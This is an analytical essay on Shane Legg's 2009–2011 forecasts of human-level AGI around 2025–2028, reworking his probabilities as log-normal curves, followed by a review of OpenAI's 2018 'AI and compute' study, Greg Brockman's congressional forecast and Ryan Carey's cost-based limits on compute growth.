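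His first example was the deep belief network. Its building block, the restricted Boltzmann machine, has two layers of units, with connections between the layers but none within a layer. The lower layer holds the data, such as the pixels of a picture, and the upper layer learns a representation from which the machine can roughly reconstruct the picture. The programmer then uses the upper layer as the data for another machine, trains that machine in the same way, and repeats the process to add more layers. Nobody has to label the pictures, because the network learns by reconstructing them.

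Legg listed several other candidates. Slow feature analysis searches for features that change slowly, because the identity of a person in view lasts longer than the brightness of any one pixel. Liquid or echo state computation feeds a signal into a fixed, tangled network and trains only the part that reads out the answer. He liked how much this simple design achieved and suspected that some of the brain's processing might be similar.

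Hardware mattered because it could shorten experiments. Legg had read a paper in which graphics cards trained large deep belief networks about 100 times faster than ordinary processors, which would cut a 100-day experiment to one day.

Whether a single family of algorithms could replace the cortex depends on how the brain works. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a later forum essay, argues that the brain is mostly a general-purpose learner, in which case a good enough general learning algorithm could replace much of it. The essay contrasts this with the view that evolution built the brain from many specialised modules. Engineers might then have to work out each module separately, which could take far longer. Legg's ten-year guess makes much more sense if the brain is mostly a general-purpose learner.

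It was also a guess about a subject he had not yet studied closely. He hoped to spend most of the following year on these methods and to understand them better by his next annual update.

### The Halloween scenario

Five weeks before the post, on 31 October 2009, Legg told a similar story as a scenario. He was speaking to an audience of 50 at Birkbeck College in London, at a meeting chaired by the technologist David Wood. The last of his 43 slides, according to Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, made three assumptions about the early 2020s:

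- Desktop computers running at a petaflop, 10^15 FLOPS, would be widely available.
- Researchers would have powerful algorithms that, in Wood's words, "explain and replicate deep belief networks".
- Neuroscientists would understand reinforcement learning in the brain fairly well.

Given all three, Legg expected many research groups to be working on brain-like AGI designs. Some would get promising results and gain access to the exaflop supercomputers of the day. A program that was almost at human level on a desktop would suddenly have 1,000 times as much computing power, equal to about 15 years of hardware progress if speeds double every 18 months. Wood described the possible result as a machine superintelligence with completely unpredictable consequences. Moravec had also imagined a thousandfold gap between a robot's computer and the factory supercomputer that would train it, but he expected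 the result to be better robots.

The "nightmare" was that nobody would have a practical theory of how to make such a machine safe. Legg observed that the people working on "Friendly AI", a framework for guaranteeing a system's safety no matter how intelligent it became, did not expect much progress by then.

The desktop assumption was modest. A PC with two high-end graphics cards already reached 10^13 FLOPS, so desktop machines needed to become a hundred times faster in about 12 years, which meant doubling in speed every 22 months. For the third assumption, Legg reported that neuroscientists could switch parts of the reward system on and off in new genetically modified mice to find out what each part did. He had asked a number of researchers whether they would understand the system before 2020, and they typically answered that they should manage it well before then.

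Much of the talk concerned a route to AGI unrelated to the brain. In his abstract, published in *Machine super intelligence* (Wood, 2009), Legg said he would describe AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent devised by his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could explain what it has observed, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and chooses the actions that should bring the most reward. No real computer can run it, but a simplified version called MC-AIXI could already learn noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors, small mazes and simple computer games such as Pac-Man without built-in knowledge of good play. Its developers were then teaching it draughts.

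One program learned all of these games, which was evidence of generality. But the scenario required a program almost as capable as a person within about 12 years, and this one was very far from that. In December Legg left AIXI out and argued only from the brain and machine learning.

In *The Teenies*, his forecast for the decade, Legg expected more groups to start AGI projects, especially from 2015, and to become steadily better funded and more mainstream. Some would build small AGIs that learned to do interesting things but were "nowhere near human level intelligence". This left only a few years after the decade ended to reach human level by his predicted date.

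### Where 2025 came from

Legg had settled on 2025 before he did any of this reasoning. In December 2009 he wrote that he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025 for the last ten years, or since about 1999. *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Patel's interview with him during his time at Google DeepMind, dates the underlying beliefs to around 2001, after he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The two accounts differ by a year or two, but both put the forecast well before his doctorate and his work in neuroscience.

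TIME reported that Legg's prediction back then was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. That doesn't quite match his 2009 post, where 2025 is his long-standing date and 2028 is a new result from trying to quantify his beliefs more systematically.

Legg also did not simply copy the year from Ray Kurzweil, whose date was four years later. Kurzweil recalled in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast that his 1999 book gave 2029 as the year when computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to hold a conversation well enough to be mistaken for a person.

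Legg told Patel that the book convinced him that computing power would grow exponentially for at least a few decades, and that the amount of data in the world would too. As both grew, algorithms that could use them would become more valuable, so researchers would have a growing incentive to look for them. Better algorithms would in turn make computing and data more valuable, which would attract more investment. From these trends he worked out that during the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on significantly more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He thought big things would start to happen then and would eventually lead to AGI.

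Unlike the December post, this argument gives a reason to expect AGI some time after the early 2020s. It assumes only that people find what they have a strong incentive to look for, so it doesn't depend on neuroscience. But Legg gave this account after language models trained on enormous amounts of text had made the role of data obvious, and hindsight may have made it neater than his reasoning at the time. The 2009 post doesn't mention the growth of data. *The Teenies* does mention "ever increasing quantities of data", as a reason for machine learning to become more important, so he had the idea by early 2010 at the latest.

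Legg's 2009 analysis added a more detailed account of what an AGI might contain, a ten-year guess for its hardest component, and a probability distribution around the date, but the most likely year stayed the same. He gave readers no way to tell whether a year of neuroscience had confirmed his earlier assumptions or he had fitted a new argument to an old date.

### Joining the hardware to the algorithms

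Set side by side, the parts of the forecast have very different support:

| Part | What Legg expected | When | What he based it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers | 10^18 FLOPS | By 2020 | 50 years of data and IBM's plans |
| Supercomputers | 10^20 FLOPS | Before 2030 | The same trend, slightly slower |
| Reward system | A good understanding of how the brain does it | Within ten years | Answers from researchers in the field |
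| Cortex | Machine learning that fills its role | Within ten years | His own guess |
| Complete AGI | Roughly human level | About 2025 | A date he had held for ten years |

Only the supercomputer forecasts in Legg's argument extend a measured trend. If computing power is no longer the obstacle, the date depends on the algorithms, so these forecasts, the best-supported part of his argument, have the least influence on it.

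Legg expected all the components by about 2020, which left five years for someone to combine them into a working mind. He gave no reason why that should take five years rather than two or twenty. He didn't think it would be easy, and told a reader who had sent him a list of steps towards AGI that there were "still some serious mountains to be climbed" in the details of how some key parts would work.

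Faster computers help in the search for algorithms, and Legg noted that they also make less efficient algorithms usable. A delay in hardware would therefore delay AGI to some extent. But Legg had no estimate of how much doubling computer speed would accelerate the search. Hanson had found the same gap in Moravec's model a decade earlier.

Wood (2010) ran into this problem when he tried to answer readers' questions about whether AI was feasible. He wrote that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more powerful chips, could not answer them without an estimate of progress in software. He knew of no such estimate and asked anyone who did to share it.

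People can measure progress in algorithms for some problems. *Anticipating the singularity* (2008), an earlier post on Wood's blog, quotes Geordie Rose's calculation of how long it would take to factor a 75-digit number. One of the fastest supercomputers of 2007 would have taken ten years with the best method of 1977. An Apple II, a home computer from 1977, would have taken three years with the method of 2007. In this case, 30 years of better algorithms gave a larger speedup than 30 years of better machines.

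Rose could make the comparison because mathematicians already had a working but slow method in 1977. In 2009 nobody had an algorithm for AGI that worked at any speed, so there was no trend to extrapolate. The best substitute Legg could find was expert opinion. He had asked experts about the reward system, which he considered the easier half, but he quoted none on the cortex.

### Whose opinion should count

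In the comments, Carl Shulman, a researcher interested in the long-term future of AI, challenged this reliance on a few experts. Legg had put a 90% chance on AGI arriving between 2018 and 2036. Shulman thought that most people of similar ability and knowledge would disagree, and that anyone so confident needed a good explanation of why those people had reached different conclusions.

Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about using it to design an AGI and also thought about the exponential growth of computing. The ones he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He conceded that this was quite likely a selection bias, both in whom he asked and in who bothers to study all three subjects. The bias is serious, because people who doubt that AGI is near have little reason to learn neuroscience to build one. A fairer sample would have been hard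 to find. Legg told another reader that most of the AGI researchers he knew never mentioned AGI in their papers because they feared other academics would think they were cranks.

Shulman then said that Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with "very strong AI and neuroscience expertise", disagreed very strongly with Legg's estimates, especially the 90%. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered. As far as he remembered, Tenenbaum approached the question through cognitive science, which studies how people think and learn, largely through their behaviour. Legg doubted that this would contribute much to AGI.

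Shulman asked Legg how much cognitive science he had read, and Legg said not a lot. People had once sent him a few papers as examples of good work, and he had found them shaky and speculative, "almost like philosophy rather than science". He thought the solid answers were coming from machine learning and neuroscience.

This view has some merit as a view about method. Neuroscience had confirmed that a particular algorithm operates in the brain, and an engineer can use that directly. But it is a poor answer to Shulman, who had asked about Legg's confidence. Even if Tenenbaum was studying the wrong things, he could have been right that AGI was further off or harder to date. Shulman did not pass on Tenenbaum's reasons, so Legg had no argument to rebut. But the disagreement of a well-qualified person was itself a reason to widen the range, and Legg left it unchanged.

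Foresight Institute's *Is the brain a reasonable AGI design* quoted the neuroscience passage at length, called Legg one of the leading AGI researchers and tended to agree with his predictions, but it added no evidence of its own.

A more specific objection came from a reader who had gone through a fair number of neuroscience papers over the previous year. He had got at least one new idea from work on the hippocampus, a region important for memory, but had found nothing distinctly relevant to AGI and, as always, no timeline for when things would become clearer. Legg replied that many people had told him over the years that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, and that the brain's use of it was a good hint that they were wrong. He also counted as hints the brain's switching between habit and planning and its internal rewards for informative cues. As such hints accumulate, he wrote,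 the space known to contain a working design "contracts exponentially".

If each hint rules out half of the remaining designs, ten independent hints leave about one in a thousand. That would greatly help somebody building an AGI. But to estimate a date from this, Legg would also have needed to know how many designs there were to begin with, how many hints neuroscientists would find each year, and how long it would take to test the remaining designs.

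## What Legg's probabilities say when worked out

Legg's argument gave little reason to prefer one year over those close to it, but he did say how unsure he was. He published three sets of numbers between December 2009 and December 2011, and they are slightly inconsistent.

The first distribution, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, has a mode of about 2025, a mean of 2028 and a 90% region from 2018 to 2036.

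The second dates from 2011, when a member of the forum LessWrong was emailing experts questions about the risks of AI. The member asked Legg by what years he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050.

He posted the third on his blog on 31 December 2011, writing that he was leaving his prediction unchanged. He described the curve as log-normal, with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, and excluded disasters such as nuclear war.

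This last version is the easiest to work with because a log-normal distribution has only two parameters, and the mean and mode determine both. Once we choose a year to count from, we can calculate the probability Legg gave to any date.

### The log-normal distribution

A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve. A comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post about a forecasting group's estimates, gives a reason to use this distribution for waiting times: a forecast seems about as likely to be twice the actual wait as half of it. A bell curve would instead make a forecast as likely to be five years too early as five years too late. It would also give some probability to dates before the count begins, which a log-normal curve rules out.

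The mean is later than the median because late errors are bigger than early ones. Suppose the median wait is 15 years, and the true wait is equally likely to be 15 years multiplied by 1.5 or divided by 1.5, which gives 22.5 years or 10. The average is 16.25 years, because the late error adds 7.5 years and the early one removes only 5. The mode, or most likely year, is earlier than the median because half the probability has to fit into the 15 years before the median, while the other half spreads over all the years after it.

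The size of these gaps depends on the spread of the curve, σ (sigma):

mode = median × e^(−σ²)

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Dividing the second formula by the first removes the median and gives the spread directly:

σ² = (2/3) × ln(mean ÷ mode)

### Legg's last version in full

Legg didn't say when his waiting time began. The natural choice is the start of 2012, the day after he posted. The mean is then 16 years away and the mode 13:

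σ² = (2/3) × ln(16/13) = 0.138, so σ is about 0.37

median = 16 × e^(−0.069) = 14.9 years, which is late 2026

The 10% and 90% points of a bell curve are 1.28σ below and above the middle. Here that means dividing or multiplying the median by e^(1.28 × 0.37), or about 1.6. The 10% point is 9.3 years away, in early 2021, and the 90% point is 24 years away, in early 2036.

The starting year is an assumption, but it makes little difference. If we count from 2000 instead, roughly when Legg first settled on 2025, the median stays in late 2026 and the outer points move to about 2019 and 2038. We do need some sensible starting year, though, because a log-normal distribution over the calendar year itself, with the same mean and mode, would have given a 10% chance of AGI by 1947.

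Legg's interview answers are much more spread out than his December curve. He gave a 10% chance by 2018, whereas the curve gives less than 1% by the start of that year. He gave 90% by 2050, and the curve gives more than 99%. He set aside catastrophes in both cases, so they can't explain the difference.

A log-normal curve starting in September 2009, with a σ of about 0.62, passes through all three of Legg's interview answers. Its mode is 2022 and its mean is about 2032, so it is a different forecast from the one on his blog, and the two sets of numbers can't both exactly describe one unchanged prediction. Legg may have given quick, round answers to an emailed question, or the mean and mode on his blog may have been a rough summary of a belief with longer tails.

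A year after publishing his 2009 forecast, Legg described it as log-normal too. If the distribution starts at the beginning of 2010, the range with 5% of the probability on each side runs from mid-2019 to early 2040, which is later at both ends than his range of 2018 to 2036. The shortest range that contains 90% of the probability runs from early 2018 to mid-2037, which is much closer to his. Legg probably reported something like the shortest range. If so, nearly all of the remaining 10% was for dates after 2036, and a reader who assumed 5% on each side would have overestimated his confidence in an early arrival.

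### What happens if AGI doesn't arrive

To update Legg's forecast after years without AGI, we remove the probability he gave to those years and scale up the rest so that it adds up to 100% again. This ignores any other evidence about whether AGI is getting closer or further away.

| No AGI by the start of | Probability used up | New median | Chance of AGI by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | None | Late 2026 | 64% |
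| 2020 | 5% | Early 2027 | 62% |
| 2024 | 28% | Start of 2029 | 50% |
| 2027 | About half | Early 2031 | 27% |

If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2027, Legg's forecast won't have failed badly, since he gave that outcome a probability of about one half. The forecast's median will then be a little over four years later than it was in 2012, even though 15 years will have passed.

Legg's interview answers start with a later median and a longer tail, so they change differently as years pass without AGI. If there is no AGI by the start of 2027, their median moves from 2028 to about 2036.

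The 2024 row helps to explain why Legg kept giving 2028 even as the years went by. In October 2023, Patel read the December 2011 forecast back to him, and Legg said there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He expected somebody to tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, so he evidently meant by the end of 2028. The 2011 curve gives almost exactly the same probability after nearly 12 years without AGI. Nothing in the interview suggests that he had done this calculation, but his answer was the right one for somebody who had held the 2011 forecast and since learned only that AGI hadn't arrived.

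By 2026 Legg's estimate was higher than his old curve implied. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* says that in September Legg thought it premature to declare that AGI had been achieved, but was still comfortable with a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028. The old curve gave about 30% by then. Inc. Russia has since reported that he raised his figure to 65%. Time passing without AGI lowers the probability of reaching it by 2028, so Legg must be relying on evidence of faster progress, an easier target than he had in mind in 2011, or both.

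### Whether the range was too narrow

Shulman had objected that 90% was too much to put on a window of 18 years when other informed people disagreed. A simple calculation shows the force of this. Suppose that people as able and well informed as Legg would, on average, give that window a 30% chance. If he has no particular reason to trust his own judgement over theirs, he might give the two views equal weight:

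(0.5 × 90%) + (0.5 × 30%) = 60%

To stay at 90%, Legg has to give the others almost no weight, which he can justify only if he knows what they got wrong. The only support he offered was that the few people he had asked agreed with him, and he conceded a likely selection bias, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence.

A 2011 survey suggests that the disagreement was real. According to AI Impacts, the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford, polled participants at its 2011 Winter Intelligence conference on the impacts of AGI. Their median estimate for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050. Legg's December 2011 curve gives less than a 1% chance of AGI arriving after the start of 2050. The typical participant, who was interested enough in AGI to attend a conference about it, gave that outcome about a 50% chance.

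Two other sets of answers use the same three probabilities as Legg's interview. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* gives the median dates from surveys of AI researchers. Open Philanthropy reports the answers of one group of experts but warns that they disagreed widely.

| Forecast | 10% | 50% | 90% | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, December 2009 (calculated) | Late 2020 | Late 2026 | Mid-2036 | 16 |
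| Legg, 2011 interview | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 | 32 |
| Legg, 31 December 2011 (calculated) | Early 2021 | Late 2026 | Early 2036 | 15 |
| AI researchers (*Superintelligence Reading Group 2*) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 53 |
| Experts (Open Philanthropy) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 46 |

Legg's and the researchers' 10% dates are surprisingly close together, so they largely agreed on how soon AGI might come if things went well. They disagreed about how long it might take if things went badly, and Legg's blog forecasts look overconfident on that question. His December curve gives only about a 6% chance that the wait would be more than double, or less than half, the median of 15 years, which seems far too low given that nobody knew how to build AGI.

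The researchers weren't necessarily better forecasters. Armstrong and Sotala, who collected past predictions about AI, found that experts contradicted one another and tended to expect AI 15 to 25 years after the date of their prediction. Legg's 2009 forecast fits the pattern, with its mode 16 years away and its mean 19. But he had been predicting 2025 since about 1999, when it was 26 years away, so his forecast avoids the usual worry that the predicted date keeps receding.

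Legg told TIME in 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, had both thought he was "pretty crazy" to make his prediction. By then, both had moved closer to his view and expected human-level AI within five to 20 years. Their shift gives some support to Legg's willingness to name an early date, but less to his narrow range, because their range extended to 2043 and his December curve leaves only a 2% or 3% chance of AGI arriving after that.

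Legg's interview answers come much closer to what Shulman was asking for. The curve that fits them gives a little over a 60% chance, rather than 90%, that the date falls between 2018 and 2036. There is no sign that Shulman had persuaded him, though, and by the end of the year Legg was again publishing the narrower forecast.

### How a mean became a median

Legg's 2009 post gives 2028 as the mean of his forecast for AGI and doesn't give a 50% date. His forecast of a 50% chance by 2028 appears in the 2011 interview, though summaries commonly date it to 2009. TIME correctly traces it to the interview, but IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* credits it to his blog in 2011, where 2028 was still the mean.

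It's easy to confuse a forecast's mean with its median, the date by which the probability reaches 50%, and Legg encouraged this mistake. When Patel read him a forecast with a mean of 2028, Legg restated it as a 50% chance by 2028 without noting the difference.

The mistake makes very little difference for the blog forecasts. In both the 2009 and December 2011 curves, the median is only a little over a year earlier than the mean, and the chance of AGI by the start of 2028 is about 57%, so the popular summary slightly understates how confident Legg was. AIgazine's *AGI probability forecast from 2009 points to 2028 timeline* describes a graph of the 2009 forecast in which the cumulative probability passes 50% in the late 2020s, which fits this calculation.

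The same slip would matter more with the interview answers, because their longer tail puts the mean about four years after the median. The slip also affects how to score him. If human-level AI arrived in the middle of 2027, that would be slightly later than the median of his 2009 forecast, but earlier than the 50% date he gave in the interview.

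## OpenAI's 2018 measurement of training compute

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published *AI and compute*, an OpenAI study of how much computing researchers had used to train individual AI systems. Legg's hardware graph had shown the speed of the best supercomputers, whatever people used them for. *AI and compute* found that the computing used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling about every three and a half months. Legg had expected supercomputers to double in speed about every 17 months.

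### What Amodei and Hernandez measured

AI advances through better algorithms, more data and more computing. Amodei and Hernandez studied computing because it is by far the easiest of the three to measure. They chose 15 systems that were fairly well known, had used a lot of computing for their time and had enough published detail to estimate how much they used.

For each system, OpenAI estimated the number of operations used to train one model. It chose this measure over the speed of a single graphics card or the capacity of the biggest data centre because it thought this was the best guide to how powerful the best models were. A company with a huge data centre can't necessarily use all of it to train one network, because programmers have to split the work among chips, which then spend time exchanging results.

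Training compute is the product of four things:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × training time

Of these, Moore's law covers only the speed of the chips. A laboratory can also buy more chips or run them for longer, so training compute can grow much faster than chips improve. We can see this by comparing AlexNet with Neural Architecture Search, a Google project of 2016 that trained 12,800 networks to find a good design:

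| | AlexNet (2012) | Neural Architecture Search (2016) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics cards | 2 | 800 | 400 times |
| Peak speed of each card, in 10^12 FLOPS | 1.58 | 4.2 | 2.7 times |
| Days of training | 5.5 | 28 | 5.1 times |
| Assumed share of peak speed in use | 33% | 33% | None |
| Training compute, in petaflop/s-days | 0.0057 | 31 | 5,400 times |

Faster cards account for a factor of less than three. This comparison covers only two systems, but it fits OpenAI's explanation of the trend. OpenAI attributed some of the growth to custom chips, but most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. The trend therefore partly reflects rising spending, which a company can increase a thousandfold only if it starts from a small sum.

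### Both methods applied to AlexNet

Amodei and Hernandez estimated a system's training compute in two ways. The first was to count operations, which they did when a paper described the network in enough detail. For AlexNet, they multiplied the operations per image by the 108 million image passes and got 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

Where they couldn't count operations, they worked from the hardware. AlexNet's creators had reported that training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOPS, or 0.00158 petaflops. Cards rarely run at their peak, because they spend time waiting for data, so Amodei and Hernandez assumed that a program used 33% of it:

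2 cards × 0.00158 petaflops × 5.5 days × 0.33 = 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

(OpenAI rounded an intermediate step and published 0.0058.) The 33% is a guess based on OpenAI's own experience, so it is reassuring that the two methods agree so closely. They also agree fairly well for the other systems with both calculations:

| System | Counting operations | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, image recognition | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
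| Seq2Seq, translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG, image recognition | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| DeepSpeech2, speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 |

All figures are in petaflop/s-days. The largest disagreement is about 40%, well within the factor of two to three that OpenAI aimed for. A threefold error would equal only 1.6 doublings, or about five months on this trend.

The estimate for Google's neural translation system is much less certain. OpenAI knew the hardware and training time of a research version, but the production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data, for one epoch instead of ten. That implied 10 to 100 times as much computing, so OpenAI multiplied the research version's figure of about 2.5 petaflop/s-days by 32, the geometric mean of that range, and got 79.

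OpenAI also counted every addition or multiplication as one operation, regardless of how many digits the chip kept. Chips can do less precise arithmetic faster, so some of the growth may come from researchers switching to it.

### The growth and the eras

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, used the most training compute of any system in the study. Carey's figure for it is 1,860 petaflop/s-days, which is 344,000 times OpenAI's lower estimate for AlexNet, or 18.4 doublings. AlexNet appeared 61 months earlier, in September 2012, so training compute doubled every 3.3 months on average between the two. The line OpenAI fitted through all 15 systems gives a doubling time of 3.43 months.

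Summaries of the study give the doubling time for training compute as either 3.5 or 3.4 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves the original wording, which gave 3.5 months and compared it with an 18-month doubling time for Moore's law, a rate that would have produced only a 12-fold increase over the same period. OpenAI's later text gives 3.4 months and a two-year doubling time for Moore's law, which would have produced a sevenfold increase. The caption gives 3.43 months in one version and 3.4 in the other, so the change seems to reflect rounding rather than a finding that growth had sped up.

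OpenAI divided the period into eras by what limited the size of training runs. Before 2012, researchers seldom used graphics cards for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014, most of the charted results used one to eight cards, because few people had the software to train on more. These results took between 0.001 and 0.1 petaflop/s-days of compute.

From 2014 to 2016, large projects used faster cards, 10 to 100 at a time, and reached 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days of training compute. They mostly relied on data parallelism, in which every card holds a copy of the network, works through different examples and pools its results with the others. The cards process a large batch of examples before each change to the weights. Beyond some point, larger batches make each change only slightly better, so adding cards brought diminishing returns.

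In 2016 and 2017 researchers found ways around this. Some learned to train with huge batches. Architecture search trains thousands of candidate networks, which can run in parallel with little communication. AlphaGo Zero used expert iteration, in which the program searches ahead to find better moves than its network would choose alone, then trains the network to choose those moves directly. Thousands of games can run at once, so the method can use a great many chips. Google's custom chips for neural networks, called TPUs, and faster connections between chips also helped.

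In 2019 OpenAI extended its data back to the perceptron, an early neural network from 1959. Training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, roughly keeping pace with Moore's law. These older estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten, but an error of that size hardly affects a growth rate measured over 53 years and about 26 doublings.

The "AI winters", when funding and enthusiasm collapsed, barely appear in the older data. One reason may be that OpenAI counted only systems that learn. This excluded expert systems, which follow rules written by people and attracted much of the investment in those decades.

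### How much depends on AlphaGo Zero

Fifteen systems is a small sample for a trend with such large implications. Two of them, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, are closely related programs that DeepMind published about two months apart. Both come at the end of the period, where a high value raises the slope of a fitted line the most.

OpenAI published calculations for 11 of the other 13 systems. If we fit a line to those 11 and AlphaGo Zero, using the month each first appeared, the doubling time is about 3.2 months, close to OpenAI's figure for all 15. Without AlphaGo Zero, the line is only slightly less steep, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

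DQN, DeepMind's 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, steepens the line about as much as AlphaGo Zero does, because it is a very low point near the start. OpenAI calculated that it used only 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, a two-hundredth of AlexNet's total from a year earlier, so it hardly belongs among systems that used a lot of computing for their time. Leaving out both DQN and AlphaGo Zero gives a doubling time of about 4.1 months.

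*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found similar growth in a larger sample. Across 31 systems from the period between AlexNet and AlphaZero, the doubling time was 3.7 months (95% range 2.8 to 6.2). Without seven unusually large systems, a group that begins with the first AlphaGo, it was 4.5 months (95% range 3.2 to 7.8). Both ranges include OpenAI's 3.4 months, the second only just, but they also include growth rates that lead to very different amounts of training compute. Over five years, a 3.4-month doubling time multiplies training compute by about 200,000 and a 4.5-month doubling time by about 10,000.

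The 300,000-fold figure is more sensitive than the doubling time to which systems are counted. Without the two DeepMind programs, the largest system with a published calculation is Google's translator, whose estimate includes a rough 32-fold adjustment. The total increase would then be about 15,000-fold. If we distrust the adjustment and use Neural Architecture Search instead, the increase would be between 4,000-fold and 6,000-fold.

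The study also contained no training run larger than AlphaGo Zero, which was already seven months old, or about two doubling times, when the study came out. In hindsight, this was a sign that the trend was slowing. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021.

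The graph also leaves out most AI research. Garfinkel pointed out in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* that it covers only the best-funded projects, so it is of little use to someone who thinks progress depends on how much computing a typical talented researcher has. OpenAI also listed important results that needed very little computing. One was *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, the network design behind later language models. Training the transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about as much as a good image network of 2014 and roughly a twenty-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero used in the same year.

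### What OpenAI claimed about the future

Amodei and Hernandez thought it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". They thought it could continue for several more years if there was enough economic incentive.

OpenAI gave several reasons why the growth in training compute could continue. Start-ups were designing chips specifically for AI, and some promised large gains in efficiency within a year or two. Researchers could combine the new methods of parallel training, such as by running an architecture search in which each candidate network also trains on many chips. Spending could also grow a great deal. OpenAI believed that the largest runs used hardware that had cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Companies already owned large fleets of chips for running finished models and could use some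 for training.

Amodei and Hernandez also wrote that cost would eventually limit how many chips laboratories could add, and physics would limit how efficient chips could become. They considered the absolute limits "far away", which was truer of the money required than of the time it would take to reach them. If computing grew tenfold a year and prices did not fall, a $5 million budget would grow 200,000-fold, to $1 trillion, in a little over five years.

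Amodei and Hernandez declined to predict how long the trend would last or what would happen while it did. Their study doesn't mention AGI or put a date on any capability. They claimed that more computing seemed to lead predictably to better performance in many existing fields, but that massive computing sometimes just exposes the shortcomings of current algorithms. They concluded that people should prepare for systems "far outside today's capabilities" and start work on safety and malicious use right away. That advice depends only on a reasonable chance that the growth continues.

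### Brockman's five years

Greg Brockman was bolder in his spoken testimony to Congress the following month. In his written testimony, he said that OpenAI expected the trend to continue, but did not say for how long. He mentioned five years only in a separate, weaker claim that existing technology allowed "substantial increases in compute each year" for at least that period. A doubling every year would satisfy that claim. He based his optimism partly on more than 45 hardware start-ups that OpenAI was following, most of which were building on proven technology.

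The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the record of the 26 June hearing, contains a stronger forecast. After describing the doubling every three and a half months, Brockman said, "we expect this to continue for the next five years". He added that this assumed only proven hardware and no breakthroughs such as quantum or optical computing.

His next remark shows that he meant the full rate. He compared the growth since 2012 to a phone battery going from lasting a day to lasting 800 years, and said that after five more years it would last 100 million years. That further 125,000-fold increase would require a doubling every 3.5 months. When a congressman asked why he thought AGI might come sooner than government experts did, he spoke of about ten orders of magnitude of growth. Multiplying the 300,000-fold increase since 2012 by the projected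 125,000-fold increase gives slightly more than that.

Under the spoken forecast, starting from AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run of mid-2023 would use about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, which is specific enough to check.

### Carey's objection: the cost

Brockman's condition about proven hardware did not account for cost. Ryan Carey calculated the cost two weeks after the hearing, in the same AI Impacts post that compared the trend with a human childhood.

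He used three inputs. Training compute doubles every 3.5 months, so it grows tenfold in just under a year. The price of computing falls tenfold every four years on the long-run trend, or every 12 years on more recent data. The largest experiment so far, AlphaGo Zero, had probably cost about $10 million.

Carey based the $10 million figure on two pieces of evidence. Demis Hassabis had said that the hardware for AlphaGo Zero cost as much as $35 million, but DeepMind also used it for other projects. At Google's public price of $6.50 an hour for a TPU, the final run would also have cost $35 million. Carey thought Google's internal cost was about a tenth of the public price, so he estimated about $3 million for the run and $3 million to $10 million for the whole project, including preliminary experiments.

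The cost of the largest run grows by the increase in computing minus the fall in price. In powers of ten a year:

growth in computing: 12 × log10(2) ÷ 3.5 = 1.03

growth in cost, if prices fall tenfold in 12 years: 1.03 − 0.08 = 0.95

growth in cost, if prices fall tenfold in 4 years: 1.03 − 0.25 = 0.78

So the cost rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years. Carey's own range was 1.1 to 1.4 years, because of a slip in his footnotes. He had correctly calculated that a tenfold increase in computing takes 0.97 years, but then used this number as if it meant 0.97 tenfold increases in a year. The correction shortens his results by a few months:

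| Most that anyone would spend on one experiment | Carey's estimate of when the trend reaches it | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google | 3.7 to 4.6 years | 3.5 to 4.2 years |
| $200 billion, about 1% of US GDP | 4.9 to 6.0 years | 4.5 to 5.5 years |
| $200 billion, if new hardware also makes computing 1,000 times cheaper | 8.2 to 10.2 years | 7.7 to 9.3 years |

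Carey chose 1% of GDP because it was roughly what the United States spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. The Apollo programme reached about half that share. He concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years. It could continue for much longer than a decade only if economic output also grew about tenfold a year.

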